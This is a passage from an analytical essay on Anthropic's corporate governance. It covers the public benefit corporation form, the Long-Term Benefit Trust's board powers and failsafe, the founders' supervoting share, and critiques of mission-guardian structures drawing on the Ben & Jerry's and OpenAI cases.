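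For the delay, little of this protection comes from being a PBC. The business judgment rule would also protect an ordinary company's directors if they could connect the delay to the company's long-term value, which a firm that sells to banks and insurers could easily do. The PBC form mainly changes the reasons directors can safely give. Anthropic's directors could admit that they had given up profit for humanity's sake and still win. By contrast, in *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 decision that Cook quotes for the ordinary rule, the directors of Craigslist defended an anti-takeover measure as a way to protect the site's community-service culture. The court struck the measure down because directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't openly pursue something other than value for its stockholders.

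The PBC form requires the directors to consider the public benefit of the release before they choose profit, which an ordinary board doesn't have to do. If they have considered it, the PBC safe harbor protects their choice.

### Is the freedom the point?

Some defenders of the form would accept all of this and say it is working as designed. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in a 2014 article quoted by Cook that the business judgment rule should protect directors who balance the interests in good faith. He thought one of the statute's most important effects was to free boards from *Revlon*. A PBC board selling control can ask which bidder would treat workers, customers or the environment most responsibly, which an ordinary board can't. The title of Strine's article begins "Making It Easier for Directors", which is different from requiring them to do it.

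Simmerman and colleagues similarly say the ruling confirms that PBC directors' duties have a different purpose, "as was intended", and that a disinterested, informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". They are lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, Anthropic's counsel. The firm's lawyers appear on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), and the firm also advised Anthropic on its collaboration with Amazon. Simmerman helped write Morley and colleagues' 2023 account of the Trust. Their reading of the ruling follows the opinion closely, so these connections are no reason to reject it, but they describe the PBC form from the point of view of the directors it protects.

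A better argument for lenient review is that the stockholders likely to sue, those with the strongest financial reason, want more profit. If judges closely examined every balancing decision, many of the cases would probably challenge delays, safety research and refusals to sell to dangerous customers. Judges would also have to choose between forecasts about AI that even specialists dispute. A board that wants to be careful is therefore better off with a lenient court, at least while most plaintiffs want higher returns.

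The drawback of that leniency is that a careless board gets nearly the same protection as a careful one, as long as it reads its briefing papers and keeps decent minutes. How Anthropic uses the discretion depends mostly on who sits on its board.

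## Does the Long-Term Benefit Trust add a real constraint?

Anthropic created the Trust because it thought the PBC form was too weak on its own. When it announced the Trust in 2023, Anthropic wrote that the form lets directors weigh the public's interests but "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders". Stockholders still elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. All of this pushes a board toward the stockholders' financial interests.

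The Trust moves part of the power over directors to people with no money at stake. It owns a single Class T share, which has no economic rights but lets it elect and remove most of the board. The number of seats it can fill grew in stages and has been four of seven since February 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have picked their own successors by majority vote and only have to give a board committee advance notice. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

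Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The distinction matters in a case like the disputed model, where the trustees would have to judge whether test results mean anything. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who left in 2024, had founded an organization that works on such questions. Bernanke might be better than Christiano at noticing when an institution is fooling itself, which is also useful.

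The Trust has the same purpose as Anthropic. Trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances the three interests its directors have to weigh. This gives the trustees roughly the same freedom as the directors they choose. They could fill all four seats with people picked for commercial skill and still plausibly claim to be serving that balance.

### Choosing directors instead of suing them

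A stockholder who sues over the disputed model has to learn about it in time, own enough stock and get past the PBC safe harbor, which protects directors the Trust elects as much as any others. The Trust can avoid these obstacles by replacing a director, which it can do before the release and without proving a breach of duty. It may not need to replace anyone, because a director who expects the trustees to ask why the board overruled its safety staff has a reason to read the warning carefully.

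Electing directors is also close to the only power the Trust has. Its single share, which has no economic rights, can't meet the section 367 threshold, so the Trust presumably couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit.

The Trust does not run the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, such as by ensuring that executives have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market. Releasing a model against the safety staff's advice could count as either ordinary commercial strategy or an extreme event.

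Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. Judging by the charter in force just before the listing, it would mostly have to do this through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The only outright veto that loops describes let the Trust protect itself by blocking the conversion of its Class T share into ordinary stock.

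Four seats out of seven are a majority only when someone is sitting in all of them. In early October, loops listed these directors:

- Dario and Daniela Amodei, elected by the common stockholders
- Yasmin Razavi, elected by the preferred stockholders, who were mainly investors
- Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, elected by the Trust (in Liddell's case loops inferred this)
- one empty Trust seat, which Jay Kreps had left in May

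With one seat empty, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. So for more than four months the Trust had the right to a board majority but didn't have one, and Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

The listing replaced that arrangement. In a general vote, stockholders now elect the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Zinner also reports that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or the rest of the board, the Trust can fill only three seats on its own.

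An earlier change, made by October, helped the Trust by removing a voting rule from the charter. Older versions required either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director to approve certain matters listed in a secret agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so four Trust-elected directors couldn't have acted alone on those matters.

### The failsafe

A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues described this failsafe in 2023, along with two other ways to amend the Trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The supermajority required for the failsafe rises over time, on the theory that the company will have learned more and its technology will be more dangerous.

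There's a good argument for keeping a way to end the Trust. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of modest experiment", and nobody had tried the design before. Without a way to end it, a self-appointing body that turned out to be foolish or captured would be almost impossible to remove.

But the trustees' power depends on how easily others can use the failsafe to overrule them, as Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had announced that "sufficiently large supermajorities" could overrule the Trust, but had not published the threshold. If the founders and a few big investors could reach it together, the Trust would keep its power only while they approved of its decisions.

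Stein-Perlman was also puzzled by a line in Morley and colleagues' account about who can enforce the Trust. The Trust is a purpose trust, which means it serves an aim rather than named beneficiaries, so its terms have to specify who can hold the trustees to that aim. The terms name the company and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its equity for long enough. This most likely means that these groups could go to court if trustees misused their powers. For example, an investor could argue that trustees who installed directors determined to stop sales had failed to weigh stockholders' interests. People injured by a model couldn't sue trustees for neglecting the public's interests.

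In May 2026 Fried and Reiter wrote that the full details of the failsafe were not public, and on October 7 loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the agreement with the prospectus on October 26, as Exhibit 99.1, alongside the founders' agreement. The filing resolves Stein-Perlman's complaint about disclosure, but not the worry that the failsafe leaves the Trust with little power.

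### The founders' share

Anthropic went public with five classes of common stock, and Lichtenberg notes that only Class A was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
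| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing its own directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders own only about a tenth of the stock, but the Class F share lets them choose the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they had never had extra votes, and that these were meant to help insulate them from outside stockholders. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes the filing's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

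The Class F share doesn't elect the Trust's directors, so on paper the Trust keeps its majority. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust through the failsafe. Class E stock votes only on limited matters, presumably including this one. An employee who leaves for a rival loses that stock, according to Rijo, so the vote stays with people who haven't joined a competitor.

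Morley and colleagues presented the failsafe as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, the company's leaders and employees can now use it together, while Amazon and Google hold stock that normally has no vote. Public investors' Class A shares do carry votes, but probably not enough to trigger the failsafe if the founders oppose it.

This makes the Trust a weak check on the founders, though it still has some force because they can't remove it alone. They would need support from their staff, who include the people most likely to know that a safety warning was serious. A public fight over the Trust would also embarrass a company that markets itself as careful. But the founders would have an advantage in winning staff support because they are the employees' bosses.

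The Trust looks stronger against everyone else, since an activist fund can't replace its directors. Mowshowitz also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, so it may constrain their successors much more than the founders. That could still be valuable, but the founders are making the decisions during a period they consider dangerous.

### Changing the purpose or leaving the form

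Someone who wanted to escape the balancing requirement could try to rewrite the public benefit or turn Anthropic into an ordinary corporation. Delaware's default rule is the same for both. The board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. (Before 2020, leaving the PBC form took two-thirds.)

Under that rule, the founders' 50.1% could approve or block the change however public shareholders voted. Board approval would be harder to get. With all seven seats filled, the founders' three directors would need one Trust-elected director to join them. If a Trust seat were empty and the old tie-break still applied after the listing, they could approve the change without any Trust-elected director.

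A charter can add further hurdles to changing the company's purpose, such as requiring the Trust's separate consent. That would help, since one wavering director could then no longer decide the question. But it would offer little protection against the failsafe, because founders and employees who can rewrite the Trust could first change who controls its consent, or abolish the consent, and then change the purpose. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is therefore only about as hard to change as the failsafe is to use.

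### Will commercial pressure win anyway?

Most academic critics expect bodies like the Trust to do too little. Fried and Reiter call this the standard critique and cite several versions of it. Tallarita wrote of OpenAI in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much cash. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir argue that public-interest directors usually lack stockholder backing and financial leverage, which makes their influence "largely symbolic". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, describes employees paid in stock as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission, and concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable.

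Levine Schnur and Ofir's argument fits Anthropic less well than it would fit a company whose public-interest directors are a minority. The Trust's directors don't depend on investors' votes, and together they can outvote the others. The founders have stockholder backing because they hold most of the general vote, and so far they have shared the Trust's stated aims. A conflict between the Trust and the founders would show how much influence the directors have without the founders' support.

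The need for money is a more serious problem, and the new voting structure does little to reduce it. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale alongside it, so it could survive a bad year but not many years of low revenue. Its suppliers also have leverage that doesn't depend on votes. Another $10 billion of financing from Google comes with conditions, and Rijo found that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. Zinner rightly points out that none of this shows a supplier has used these rights to apply pressure. Still, a Trust-elected director who wants a long delay would have to explain how Anthropic will pay for the chips it has ordered.

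The note's prediction that employees would favor profit matters more now than when it was published, because employees may hold the deciding vote on whether the Trust survives. It is hard to guess how they would vote, since many joined for the company's mission and many have also become rich from its stock. Class E shares have no economic rights, so employees could sell their ordinary stock and perhaps keep voting on the mission, which would slightly weaken their financial motive.

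After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Tallarita and Frazier discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). Tallarita's 2024 test was whether outsiders have both real powers and strong incentives to use them. The trustees do only moderately well on that test. They have a real power, but others can take it away. Because they have no financial stake, they have little to gain from putting profit ahead of safety, but they also lose nothing by being passive, and the easiest response to a risky release for a part-time trustee is to trust management.

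### Could the Trust do too much?

Fried and Reiter think the standard critique misses half the danger. They describe trustees like Anthropic's as self-appointed "mission guardians" who can override investors but answer to nobody. Since no one can reward guardians for getting a vague mission right, they may act destructively, hurting both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and say it has happened at both firms whose investors could not remove the guardians.

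Their first case is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Disputes stayed private for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in perpetuity, which was the reverse of what the directors wanted. (Fried discloses having testified as an expert in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.)

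The other case is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023, after which most of the directors left. Fried and Reiter add that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety later left and started potential competitors, so the attempt also harmed the safety cause it was partly meant to serve.

Two cases can't show how often such guardians fail, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that they always will. Neither case closely matches Anthropic's. Ben & Jerry's directors could make an announcement, but Unilever controlled operations and could undo its effects, whereas Anthropic has one board that runs the whole company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, notes that people still dispute why OpenAI's board fired Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid", and an independent review found a breakdown in trust. A board with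 no special mission can also fire a chief executive it no longer believes, so it's unclear how much of the damage guardianship caused.

Fried and Reiter point out that the failsafe limits the harm the trustees can do, but for the same reason limits the good they can do and makes it more likely that they will do too little. They wrote this when they understood the failsafe as a tool for investors, and the new structure changes whom it protects.

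In an Anthropic version of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, four Trust-elected directors would lose confidence in Dario Amodei and vote to remove him as chief executive. OpenAI's staff had to threaten a mass resignation to reverse a similar decision, but on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees could do so by voting. The directors would know this beforehand, so they might not remove him even when they were right to want to.

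Investors have less protection than Fried and Reiter thought in May. If the trustees and the founders agreed to give up enormous profit for safety, the public stockholders couldn't dismiss the trustees or outvote the founders. They could sell their shares or sue, though a suit would probably fail.
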